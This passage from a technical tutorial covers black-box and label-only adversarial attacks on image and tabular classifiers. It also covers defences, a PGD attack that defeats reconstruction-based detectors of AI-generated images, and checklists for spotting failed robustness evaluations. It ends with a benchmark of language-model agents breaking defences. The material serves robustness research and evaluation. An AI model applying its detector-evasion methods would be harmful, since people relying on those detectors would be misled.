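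Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show how misleading small probes can be. They attacked XGBoost models, which add up the outputs of many small trees, on four sets of tabular security data. The finite-difference attack followed *ZOO*. They compared it with a random search and a label-only attack, both explained below. The figures are accuracies averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature:

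| Data | No attack | Finite differences | Labels only | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 98.1% | 98.0% | 65.3% | 36.2% |
| UNSW-NB15, network traffic | 97.4% | 88.6% | 80.6% | 29.9% |
| NF-ToN-IoT, network traffic | 99.8% | 97.3% | 51.6% | 46.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, encrypted traffic | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.4% | 43.8% |

Running only the finite-difference attack would have made these models look almost invulnerable. The attack did not fail for lack of queries, since on the phishing data it used 980 per example at each budget, compared with 150 for the random search. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 200 did not change the result. These tests varied the number of steps and the share of features probed, but not the width of the probe, which, judging by the toy forest, is the first thing to change.

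Finite differences worked somewhat better on random forests, which average many trees. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to smoother boundaries, though a random forest is also piecewise constant. On the phishing and UNSW-NB15 data, its trees could be twice as deep as XGBoost's and so could contain many more thresholds, making a small probe more likely to cross one.

The figures come from single runs on 300 examples, or 120 for the label-only attack. The attacks could also produce feature combinations that no real network traffic would have. Neither limitation could plausibly explain a gap of more than 50 percentage points between two attacks on the same model.

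### Smoothing a function that has no slope

Random noise can turn a function with jumps into one with a useful slope. Let f be the score or loss, and let u be a list of independent standard normal numbers, one per pixel. The smoothed function is

F(x) = E[f(x + σu)] = ∫ f(y) p(y − x) dy

where σ is the size of the noise and p is its density. In the second form, x appears only in p, which is smooth. The derivative therefore falls on the density and never on f, and working it out gives

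∇F(x) = E[f(x + σu) · u] / σ

This formula needs only outputs of f, and it holds even if f jumps.

In the earlier threshold example, the system outputs 1 if x plus noise with standard deviation 0.1 is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. At x = 0, the formula multiplies each output by u and divides by 0.1, so draws with negative u contribute 0 and draws with positive u contribute 10u. The average is 10 × 0.399 = 3.99, which is the slope of the expected output at x = 0, and averaging ten million gradients would have missed it.

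The estimate is noisy. A single draw has a standard deviation of 5.8, so the average of 1,000 draws has a standard error of 0.18. Subtracting the average output, 0.5, from each output before multiplying by u leaves the expected value unchanged and cuts the standard error to 0.10.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can see the noise. If the system hides it, the attacker can add more noise and apply the formula to the added noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 brings the total standard deviation to 0.112, and the estimated slope tends to 3.57, which is the correct slope slightly blurred by the extra noise.

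On the toy forest, smoothing with σ = 0.05 gives a gradient of about (9.7, −2.2, 0.2), which has the right sign for every pixel. The nearest threshold is 0.05 away, and about one draw in six crosses it. With σ = 0.01, only about three draws in ten million cross it, so after subtracting the constant score, the attacker would see only zeros, as with a narrow probe. σ has to be roughly as large as the distance to the nearest jump.

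### What random directions cost

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, use the smoothed gradient in place of backpropagation and otherwise run PGD with momentum. They query each random direction forwards and backwards:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σᵢ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

Taking the difference cancels the part of f that is the same on both sides, which would otherwise add noise without carrying any information.

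The remaining noise grows with the number of pixels d. If f is nearly linear around the image and has gradient g, then

E‖ĝ − g‖² = ‖g‖² · (d + 1) / n

For Inception-v3, which takes 268,203 pixel values, 50 pairs of queries give an estimate about 89° away from the true gradient. If every pixel matters equally, each sign in the estimate is right only about 50.5% of the time. But this small advantage adds up over all the pixels, so a step using the estimated signs changes the score about 1.1% as much as a step using the exact signs. An attack that takes many such steps can succeed long before the attacker could have measured one gradient pixel by pixel.

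Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on this network with a budget of 0.05 and three levels of access:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The first figure is about 2% of the queries needed to estimate a single gradient by changing every pixel up and down. *ZOO* avoids making that many queries by updating only a few pixels at a time, choosing important ones first and searching for a coarser perturbation. In 2018, one image-recognition service charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 if the service returned probabilities and almost $6,500 if it returned only labels.

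When the attacker sees only the top label, the attack starts from a picture of the target class and gradually blends in the original, keeping the target label throughout. Its score is the share of slightly noisy copies of the current picture that still receive the target label. As in the threshold example, the label jumps but its average under noise changes smoothly. The attack needs a large number of queries because each value of that average takes many queries and each gradient estimate needs many values.

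*A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (Rando, Traoré and colleagues, 2025) uses directions at right angles to one another, which saves some queries by not measuring nearly the same thing twice. For a linear function, the relative squared error is then d/n − 1 instead of (d + 1)/n. With as many directions as pixels, the error disappears, whereas normally distributed random directions still leave an error about as large as the gradient. With 50 directions and 268,203 pixels, the two formulas give almost the same value, so this helps mainly on small images or after the attacker has reduced the number of variables.

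Query-based gradient estimates can also be combined with EOT. *BB-Patch* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024) averages the loss over random placements of a patch and estimates the gradient from changes in that average. The attack reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.0% to 34.2%. On pictures of distracted drivers, it lowered another ResNet-50's accuracy to 51.2%, while a white-box patch, optimised with full access to the network, left accuracy at 65.7%. Full access cannot make the best possible attack weaker, so the white-box patch was probably poorly optimised.

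### Random search with large steps

An attacker who has scores doesn't need to estimate a gradient at all. The Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, tries random changes and keeps those that help. For an L∞ budget ε, it works like this:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, each colour channel of each stripe randomly raised or lowered by ε.
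2. Choose a square at a random position, and set each colour channel inside it to the original value plus or minus ε, with one random sign per channel.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the change if the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class has shrunk, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

On a picture 224 pixels wide, the first squares are about 50 pixels across. With a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, untargeted attacks failed on 0.3% of images for Inception-v3 and on none for ResNet-50. Successful attacks took an average of 197 queries on Inception-v3 and 73 on ResNet-50. These query counts are not comparable with the 11,550 above, because that attack had to produce a chosen label.

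Most of the efficiency comes from the shape of the changes. Altering a solid square took 73 queries on ResNet-50, while altering the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own sign, took 401. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that the first layers of these networks apply small square filters, and a solid square covers as many complete filters as possible.

Random search can cross flat regions because it changes each pixel by as much as the budget allows. On the toy forest with a budget of 0.12, lowering a reduces the score from 3 to 1, so the search keeps that change. Raising b then reduces the score to −1. If the forest returned only its label, the first change would have had no visible effect and the search would have discarded it.

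The same property helps against masked gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes. With an L2 budget of 2.5, the network's accuracy was 69.2% under PGD from one starting point, 36.0% after 100 restarts, and 2.4% after one run of the Square Attack. Their convergence proof covers a related search on smooth functions without a budget, so the case for using the attack on trees or masked networks rests on experiments.

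### Labels alone

A label carries information only near a boundary, where small changes can alter it. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, therefore start with a picture that already has a wrong label and follow the boundary towards the original. The starting picture is the original mixed with enough noise to be misclassified, or, in a targeted attack, any picture of the target class. Each round has three parts:

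1. Search along the line between the current picture and the original, halving the interval each time, until the picture lies just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Query many random points close by. Average their directions, counting those with a wrong label positively and the others negatively.
3. Step in the average direction, away from the boundary. Halve the step until the label stays wrong, then begin the next round.

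The original toy classifier has the margin 2a − b + 0.5c − 0.55, so the point (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) lies on its boundary. It labels about half of the random points around there "dog", and the average in step 2 tends towards the direction (−2, 1, −0.5), in which the margin falls fastest. This is the smoothed threshold estimate in three dimensions. As before, subtracting the average label reduces the estimate's variance when the points fall unevenly on the two sides of the boundary.

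Chen and colleagues' proof that the estimated direction is correct assumes a smooth underlying score. A decision tree's boundary is made of flat pieces, and the same averaging should still work on most of it, but it gives information only about the piece nearest to the current picture.

The median L∞ distances after a given number of queries were:

| Test | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
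|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

All the networks in the table are ResNets. A budget of 8/255 is 0.031, so 1,000 labels are enough for most CIFAR-10 images, and 5,000 are enough for most ImageNet images if any wrong label will do. Boundary Attack, an earlier method, made random moves and discarded those that lost the wrong label. It needed 20,000 queries to reach 0.030 on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues gain much of their advantage by also using the labels of the failed moves.

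### A stand-in model, or an exact answer

A transfer attack replaces the flat classifier with a differentiable one, such as a substitute network trained on the labels the classifier returns. An attacker who has the model can smooth it instead, replacing each test in a decision tree with a steep but smooth curve, or a nearest-neighbour vote with a weighted vote in which closer training images count more. For binary activations, BPDA can keep the real outputs in the forward pass and use the slope of a ramp in the backward pass.

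The stand-in can be a different kind of model from the one under attack. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of adversarial examples made for logistic regression, a simple linear model. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, cites large-scale experiments in which untargeted examples transferred easily, but the second model rarely gave targeted examples the intended label. This difference disappears with two classes, because the only wrong label is the intended one.

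For tree models of modest size, the attacker can find the smallest perturbation that changes the label exactly. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) writes the search as a mixed integer linear program, in which a linear function is minimised under linear constraints and some variables must be whole numbers. A 0-or-1 variable records the answer to each question in the trees, and constraints select the one leaf in each tree that matches those answers. The solver then looks for the smallest change to the input for which the values of the selected leaves add up to a different label.

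In the toy forest, the attacker needs to change two of the three votes, and the solver has to decide which two. One vote changes if a moves by just over 0.05, another if b moves by just over 0.1, and the third if c moves by just over 0.15. Moving a and b requires the smallest L∞ change, just over 0.1. When the solver finishes, it has also proved that no smaller change works.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of trees and questions, so Kantchelian and colleagues also give a faster approximate search that uses finite differences designed for trees. In their tests on digit recognition, both boosted trees and random forests were extremely easy to fool.

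### Scores that mislead the attacker

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) defends against attackers who rely on scores by altering the probabilities the classifier returns, while leaving the classifier itself unchanged. For each query, the defence computes the true gradient of the gap between the two highest probabilities. It then looks for nearby probabilities whose implied gradient points as far away from the true one as possible. The top label always stays the same, and the changes to the probabilities add up to at most 0.5. The defence adds about 15% to the computing time.

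With an L∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries, the Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.4% to 30.7%. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, it fell from 97.9% to 33.8%. The proposed explanation accounts for only part of these reductions. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the implied direction was on average 25° to 28° from the true one. By the geometry in Javeri and colleagues' theorem, an error of 28° makes a random search misjudge about 16% of very small steps, which should slow the search without stopping it. The Square Attack takes large steps, though, and the defence may distort the scores before and after such a step quite differently.

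The paper tests two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer. The first averages ten outputs for each image, as EOT does for a random defence, and succeeded on 24.0% of images. This defence is deterministic, so all ten outputs are the same and averaging them only uses up queries. The second, PendulumAttack, reverses direction when progress stalls, and succeeded on 30.1%. Both were weaker than the ordinary Square Attack, which they were meant to improve, if all three had the same L∞ budget.

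A more serious test would use an attack that does not use the scores. The defence preserves every top label, and therefore the decision boundary, so HopSkipJump would receive the same answers as from the undefended classifier. After 1,000 queries, Chen and colleagues' attack had changed no pixel by more than 8/255 in about 70% of its CIFAR-10 adversarial examples. Javeri and colleagues allow a larger perturbation budget and the same number of queries, but report only score-based attacks. The comparison is inexact because the networks differ, but a label-only attack would probably succeed much more often than 31% of the time. The defence would also have no effect on adversarial examples transferred from another model.

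### Detectors with no trained classifier

A system without a trained classifier may still have a gradient. Some detectors of AI-generated pictures use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. Many image generators contain an autoencoder, which usually rebuilds the generator's own pictures more accurately than real photographs. The detector therefore treats a low reconstruction error as a sign that the picture is generated.

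Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attack the autoencoder with ordinary PGD. With the encoder written as 𝓔 and the decoder as 𝓓, they maximise one of two losses over perturbations η within an L∞ budget:

- ‖𝓔(x) − 𝓔(x + η)‖, the change in the picture's code
- LPIPS(x + η, 𝓓(𝓔(x + η))), the reconstruction error itself

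LPIPS is a differentiable measure of how different two pictures look. The attack starts from a random perturbation. The first loss needs this because a distance has a kink at zero, so backpropagation gives no useful direction from the unaltered picture.

They tested 300 generated pictures from three generators against three detectors. AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random real one, generally fell to 0.5 (no better than guessing) or below at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. Attacking the reconstruction error directly worked better than changing the code, but altered the picture's appearance more.

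The attacker needs no access to the detector. Someone who has generated a picture with an openly available model already has that model's autoencoder, and the attack also worked against detectors that used other autoencoders. The attack may work less well for pictures from proprietary generators, whose autoencoders the attacker can't inspect.

One detector has an optional second score, which measures how well a diffusion model can remove noise from the picture's code. In a test on 100 pictures, this score became more accurate as the perturbation grew, and adding it to the detector weakened the attack, especially the version that changes the code. Neither version of the attack included this score in its loss, so the test does not show how well the combined detector would resist an attack on both scores.

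## Telling a failed attack from a robust classifier

When a classifier keeps its accuracy under attack, either it is robust or the attack has failed. An evaluator can check for a failed attack directly, and most of the checks take little compute. It is useful to confirm first that the pipeline reaches its published accuracy on unaltered images, since an error in loading or scaling them makes all later figures meaningless. The gradient should be checked next, because a faulty gradient makes the results that depend on it unreliable. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) run their gradient checks on ten images before attacking the rest.

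### Comparing the gradient with a finite difference

If g is the input gradient, backpropagation gives the slope of the loss in a direction v as the product g · v. Two evaluations of the loss give the same slope without backpropagation:

(L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)) / 2h

With a very small h, the two numbers should agree closely. If they don't, the code is computing the wrong gradient. A handwritten backward pass may contain a mistake, or a preprocessing step may run outside the software that records operations.

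A correct gradient can still be useless, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison with h about as large as a step of the attack. Take the toy cat and the direction (−1, 1, −1), which lowers a, raises b and lowers c:

| Toy classifier | Slope from backpropagation | Finite difference, h = 0.00001 | Finite difference, h = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Pixels rounded to tenths | 0 | 0 | 2.42 |
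| With the ripple | −2.68 | −2.68 | 1.47 |

All three classifiers pass the narrow comparison. The wide comparison shows that the loss rises in a direction where the gradient is zero with rounding and negative with the ripple. BPDA corrects the zero gradient caused by rounding. For the ripple, the evaluator can average the gradient over small random changes to the image. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on pixel a cancels the ripple's contribution to the gradient almost exactly and leaves the true slope of 2. An average over 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.7, so it nearly always has the right sign.

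In a picture with thousands of pixels, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope along it is tiny and hard to measure. The signs of the gradient give a better direction. If the gradient is zero, the evaluator can use the direction towards a picture of another class, because the loss must rise somewhere along that line if the classifier labels the other picture correctly. If the classifier is random, the evaluator must use the same random draw in every evaluation. After a BPDA repair, only the wide comparison makes sense, because the evaluator has deliberately replaced the exact derivative.

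In a related check for unstable losses, Pintor and colleagues sample 100 points within an L2 distance of 0.001 of the image and raise an alarm if the loss differs from its original value by 10% or more on average. This detects classifiers with abrupt jumps, such as k-Winners-Take-All, and many that behave randomly. The toy classifier with the ripple would pass because its loss changes by less than 1% over that distance, so the check cannot replace the wide comparison.

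### One step, then the curve

The next check is whether a single sign step raises the loss. On the plain toy classifier, a step of 0.15 raises it from 0.53 to 0.78. With the ripple, the same step lowers the loss to 0.50.

When the loss falls, the evaluator should try steps ten and a hundred times shorter. If a shorter step raises the loss, the gradient is correct but holds only over a short distance, and the attack needs shorter steps or some averaging. If no length works, the most likely explanation is a bug, such as a targeted attack that adds the step instead of subtracting it.

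The evaluator then runs the full attack and plots the loss for a few individual images. The loss should improve at most iterations and eventually level off. A curve that is flat from the start suggests zero gradients, and a zigzag suggests steps that are too long or a noisy gradient. If the loss improves steadily but the label never changes, the loss may be a poor proxy for misclassification. The evaluator should then try a loss based on the logits, or target each wrong class in turn. Carlini and colleagues point out that lowering the score of the correct class is a different search from raising the score of a chosen wrong one, so a set of targeted attacks can outperform an untargeted one.

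Pintor and colleagues test whether an attack's loss has levelled off by tracking the best loss so far and calculating what share of the total improvement came in the last ten iterations. They count the attack as unfinished if that share is 1% or more. For example, if the loss rose from 0.5 to 4.5 and 0.1 of that rise came in the last ten iterations, the share is 2.5%, so the attack is unfinished.

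They also found a bug in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image of the search, even when an earlier one had fooled the classifier. In one evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All, the attack found an adversarial example but discarded it for 23% of the images. The figure was 33% for a defence that transforms its input at random. The fix is to save every image that fools the classifier as soon as the search finds it.

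### Adding steps, restarts and samples

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations until doing so no longer breaks more images. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks to settle within 100 to 1,000 iterations, though an attack on one defence needed a million. Using fewer iterations to save computation is hard to justify, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Pintor and colleagues retested an ensemble of networks that vote, which its designers had tested with ten steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 48% after ten steps and 0% after 100.

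The evaluator can double the number of random starting points in the same way, and the number of draws per step if the classifier is random. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten starting points have worked well. The evaluator also needs to check the step length separately, because twenty steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by only 0.02, which is less than a budget of 0.031, and adding restarts doesn't change that.

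Once more computation stops changing the result, a different loss may still strengthen the attack, as it did against Sitawarin and colleagues' random defence. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step length, with two different losses. Against defensive distillation, accuracy under attack was 99% with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with a loss built from the logits. Against a defence that rejects suspicious images, the cross-entropy loss worked better, leaving 3% accuracy compared with 68% for the logit loss. Nobody could have known in advance which loss would work better against each defence, so it makes sense to run several.

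Evaluators should combine results from several attacks image by image. If one attack fools the classifier on half the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack, but the classifier's robust accuracy is zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore count an image as robust only if every attack on it fails.

### Removing the budget

With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should succeed on every image, because the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image uniform grey, so accuracy above random guessing (10% with ten equally common classes) means that the attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Carlini and colleagues note that the median L2 distance from a handwritten digit to the nearest one with a different label is less than 9, so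 an L2 budget of 9 is enough to replace at least half of the digits with one from another class.

An attack that fails this test is stuck and may be on a flat stretch of the loss or at a local peak. Changing the loss sometimes helps. The attack can also start from an image that already gets a wrong label and move back towards the original, as label-only attacks do.

Pintor and colleagues also applied this check to six well-regarded published robust models, using unlimited AutoPGD attacks. For five of them, the attack failed on two to five images out of ten, and for the sixth it failed on all ten. They conclude that the published evaluations are unreliable, which goes a little far for the five. The attack does get stuck sometimes, but ten images are too few to estimate well how often, and an attack that gets stuck far from the original image can still find most of the adversarial examples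 within 8/255 of it. The failures are a good reason to try other losses on those models, but they don't justify assuming that the reported accuracy is wrong by any particular amount.

### When the weaker attack wins

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking. One is that an unlimited attack fails. The other four compare a weaker attacker with a stronger one who could have done the same thing, so if the weaker attacker does better, the stronger attack is faulty.

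- A one-step attack beats an iterative attack. The iterative attacker could have taken the same step and stopped. Short steps have probably got stuck on a local peak that one long step jumps over, and random starts or longer early steps may help.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker could have ignored the weights and sent the same queries. Something in the pipeline is probably hiding or distorting the gradient, and removing parts of the defence one at a time should show which.
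- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss. A gradient attack should find them easily if they are common enough to hit by luck.
- A larger budget does not help. It allows every perturbation that the smaller one did, so success should never fall, and it should rise clearly when the budget grows a lot.

The toy classifier that rounds pixels to tenths shows the third sign. PGD started from the original image never moves, but at a budget of 0.16 the classifier labels about 2.7% of random points "dog", so a hundred random points would include at least one "dog" about 93% of the time. Real images have far more pixels and need far more samples. Carlini and colleagues recommend a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images.

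The last sign is easiest to see on a plot of accuracy against budget, extended to budgets large enough that accuracy should reach zero. If the curve flattens above zero, the attack is stuck. If it turns upwards, the step length is a likely cause, since many attacks take longer steps as the budget grows.

The second sign was visible in the original paper's results for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training. The paper's white-box attack left 80% accuracy, but examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network left only 67%, even though they were made without any knowledge of the encoding. The gap of 13 percentage points showed that the white-box attack was weak but understated how weak, because BPDA later reduced accuracy to 30%.

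The absence of warning signs is weaker evidence than their presence, since a black-box attack may do worse than a gradient attack simply because it is weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that the gradient-free attacks of 2019 did poorly against randomised classifiers. A defence that returns coarse scores can also defeat attacks that depend on scores, so they recommend including at least one attack that uses only labels. They also advise looking for individual images that only the weaker attack breaks, since an average can hide a few such images. The original evaluation of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, whose claims held up in the 2018 study, included checks for all five signs.

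### Trying the checks on published defences

Pintor and colleagues applied their checks to seven defences whose published evaluations were weak or incomplete, and repaired the attacks accordingly. Each figure is the accuracy on 100 test images:

| Defence | What the checks found | Main repair | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients | Loss on the logits | 95% | 1% |
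| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable loss, discarded successes | Average over 2,000 noisy copies; keep the best image | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable loss, discarded successes | Average over noisy copies; keep the best image | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Loss still improving | 100 steps in place of 10 | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength, a detector | Loss still improving, tiny gradients | Steps of fixed length, and more of them | 77% | 1% |
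| JPEG compression with distorted output scores | Success only on the network without the defence | BPDA through the whole pipeline | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection, a detector | Loss still improving, search stuck among rejected images | More steps; a loss that avoids rejection | 75% | 3% |

None of the repairs is new or complicated. The checks flagged no failure when PGD attacked an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, reducing their accuracy to 0% and 48% respectively. This is encouraging, but Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences that others had already broken, and they knew what had gone wrong. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how often the checks would catch an unfamiliar fault.

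Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack more directly by planting an adversarial example for it to find. For each test image they do the following:

1. Sample random points well inside the perturbation budget, and others exactly on its edge.
2. Pass all of them through the defended network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to put the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
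4. Scale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones, since very large or small logits can themselves break an attack.
5. Run the original attack on the modified classifier, starting from the unaltered image.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example within the budget, so a sound attack should find one. To measure how hard the task is, Zimmermann and colleagues also try about one random point for each query the attack makes. If random points do just as well, the test is too easy to show anything.

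PGD clearly fails on the rounding toy classifier. The planted example, (0.44, 0.56, 0.04), lies on the edge of a budget of 0.16 and rounds to (0.4, 0.6, 0), while points very close to the original cat image round to (0.6, 0.4, 0.2). A new last layer easily separates the planted example from those points, but the gradient is still zero, so PGD starting from the cat image never finds the planted example.

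The test also works for attacks that don't use gradients. A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. The attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts in the first version, and one that the detector rejects in the second. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the first version by luck but should fail the second.

Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the other two. They compare a defence with a theorem and its evaluation with the proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a wrong line, without proving the theorem false. Likewise, a reviewer can reject an evaluation that fails the test without first breaking the defence, although the defence itself might still be good. This seems reasonable, because building a complete attack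 takes much longer than running the test.

### What passing every check leaves open

The checks test for known faults. Carlini and colleagues describe the items on their checklist, which includes most of the checks above, as neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest defences of the time did not. Pintor and colleagues compare the checks to software tests, since a program that passes its tests may still have bugs.

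An attack can pass the test with planted examples and still be weak, because those examples may be easier to find than natural ones. All the attacks in a set may also fail for the same reason, so ten variants of PGD are less useful than PGD and one unrelated method. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences with adaptive attacks that were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. They started with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and added complications only when it failed, which also made failures easier to diagnose.

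Passing is also no evidence of robustness under other distances or larger budgets. Carlini and colleagues point out that even a mathematical proof of robustness usually covers only the specific images checked.

### Language-model agents as evaluators

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single attack had worked on all thirteen defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could automate them. The benchmark contains 51 defence implementations from 46 research papers, in their original, often untidy code. An agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. An attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half its original value.

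The agents worked through four tasks, much as a human evaluator would. These are the results for the best single agent in the first version of the paper, which used Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Task | Defences completed, of 51 | Lost at this task |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 | 20 |
| Make that computation differentiable | 22 | 9 |
| Fool the classifier with a single gradient step | 13 | 9 |
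| Extend the step to a full iterative attack | 11 | 2 |

Half of the 40 failures happened before any attack began. Many defences change the image in ordinary Python code that is hard to rewrite for backpropagation. For some randomised defences, the agent had a correct rewrite but discarded it because its outputs didn't exactly match the original's. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, where the agents spent most of their time calling functions that did not exist in that version.

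The checks in this section are meant to catch the kind of failure that occurred later. In one case, the agent replaced the derivative of a blocked step with the sum of the input pixels. This gave a nonzero but worthless gradient, which a wide finite difference would have exposed. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never worked out how to repair them.

The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to read. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of these. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18, but only 6 of the 51 real implementations. Success on the exercises is therefore a poor guide to success on research code.

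In the ICML version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations and that all their agents combined broke 37%. On the course exercises, the figures were 79% and 87%. These results somewhat weaken Tramèr and colleagues' claim, although agents in 2025 still failed on most real defences. The models may have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help much, so memory probably explains little of the success.

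These are 2025 figures, and nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models. Newer models would probably do considerably better, because many of the early failures were programming failures and agents have since become much better at long programming tasks. An agent's failure should count as evidence for a defence only if its attack has passed the same checks as a human evaluator's.

### From symptom to remedy

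| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation disagrees with a narrow finite difference | Bug in the backward pass, or a step outside the differentiation software | Correct the code; rewrite the step in differentiable form |
| Zero gradient | Rounding, or a very confident classifier | BPDA; a loss on the logits |
| Narrow comparison agrees, wide one does not | Flat steps or ripples in the loss | BPDA; averaging over noisy copies of the image |
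| Gradient changes from draw to draw | Random defence | EOT with more draws; many short steps; momentum |
| Loss zigzags | Steps too long, or a noisy gradient | Shorter steps; more samples |
| Loss still improving at the end | Too few steps | Double the steps until nothing changes |
| Loss improves but the label stays correct | Loss is a poor guide to success | Logit loss; target each wrong class in turn |
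| Search passes through adversarial images but returns none | Code keeps only the last image | Save every success |
| One step beats many | Search stuck on a local peak | Random starts; longer early steps |
| Transfer, queries or random points beat gradients | Gradient masking | Remove parts of the defence to find the cause, then repair that step |
| Attack fools a simplified copy but not the real pipeline | Copy leaves out part of the defence | Run the full pipeline in the forward pass |
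| Accuracy stays above zero without a budget | Search stuck far from the original image | Another loss; start from a picture of another class |
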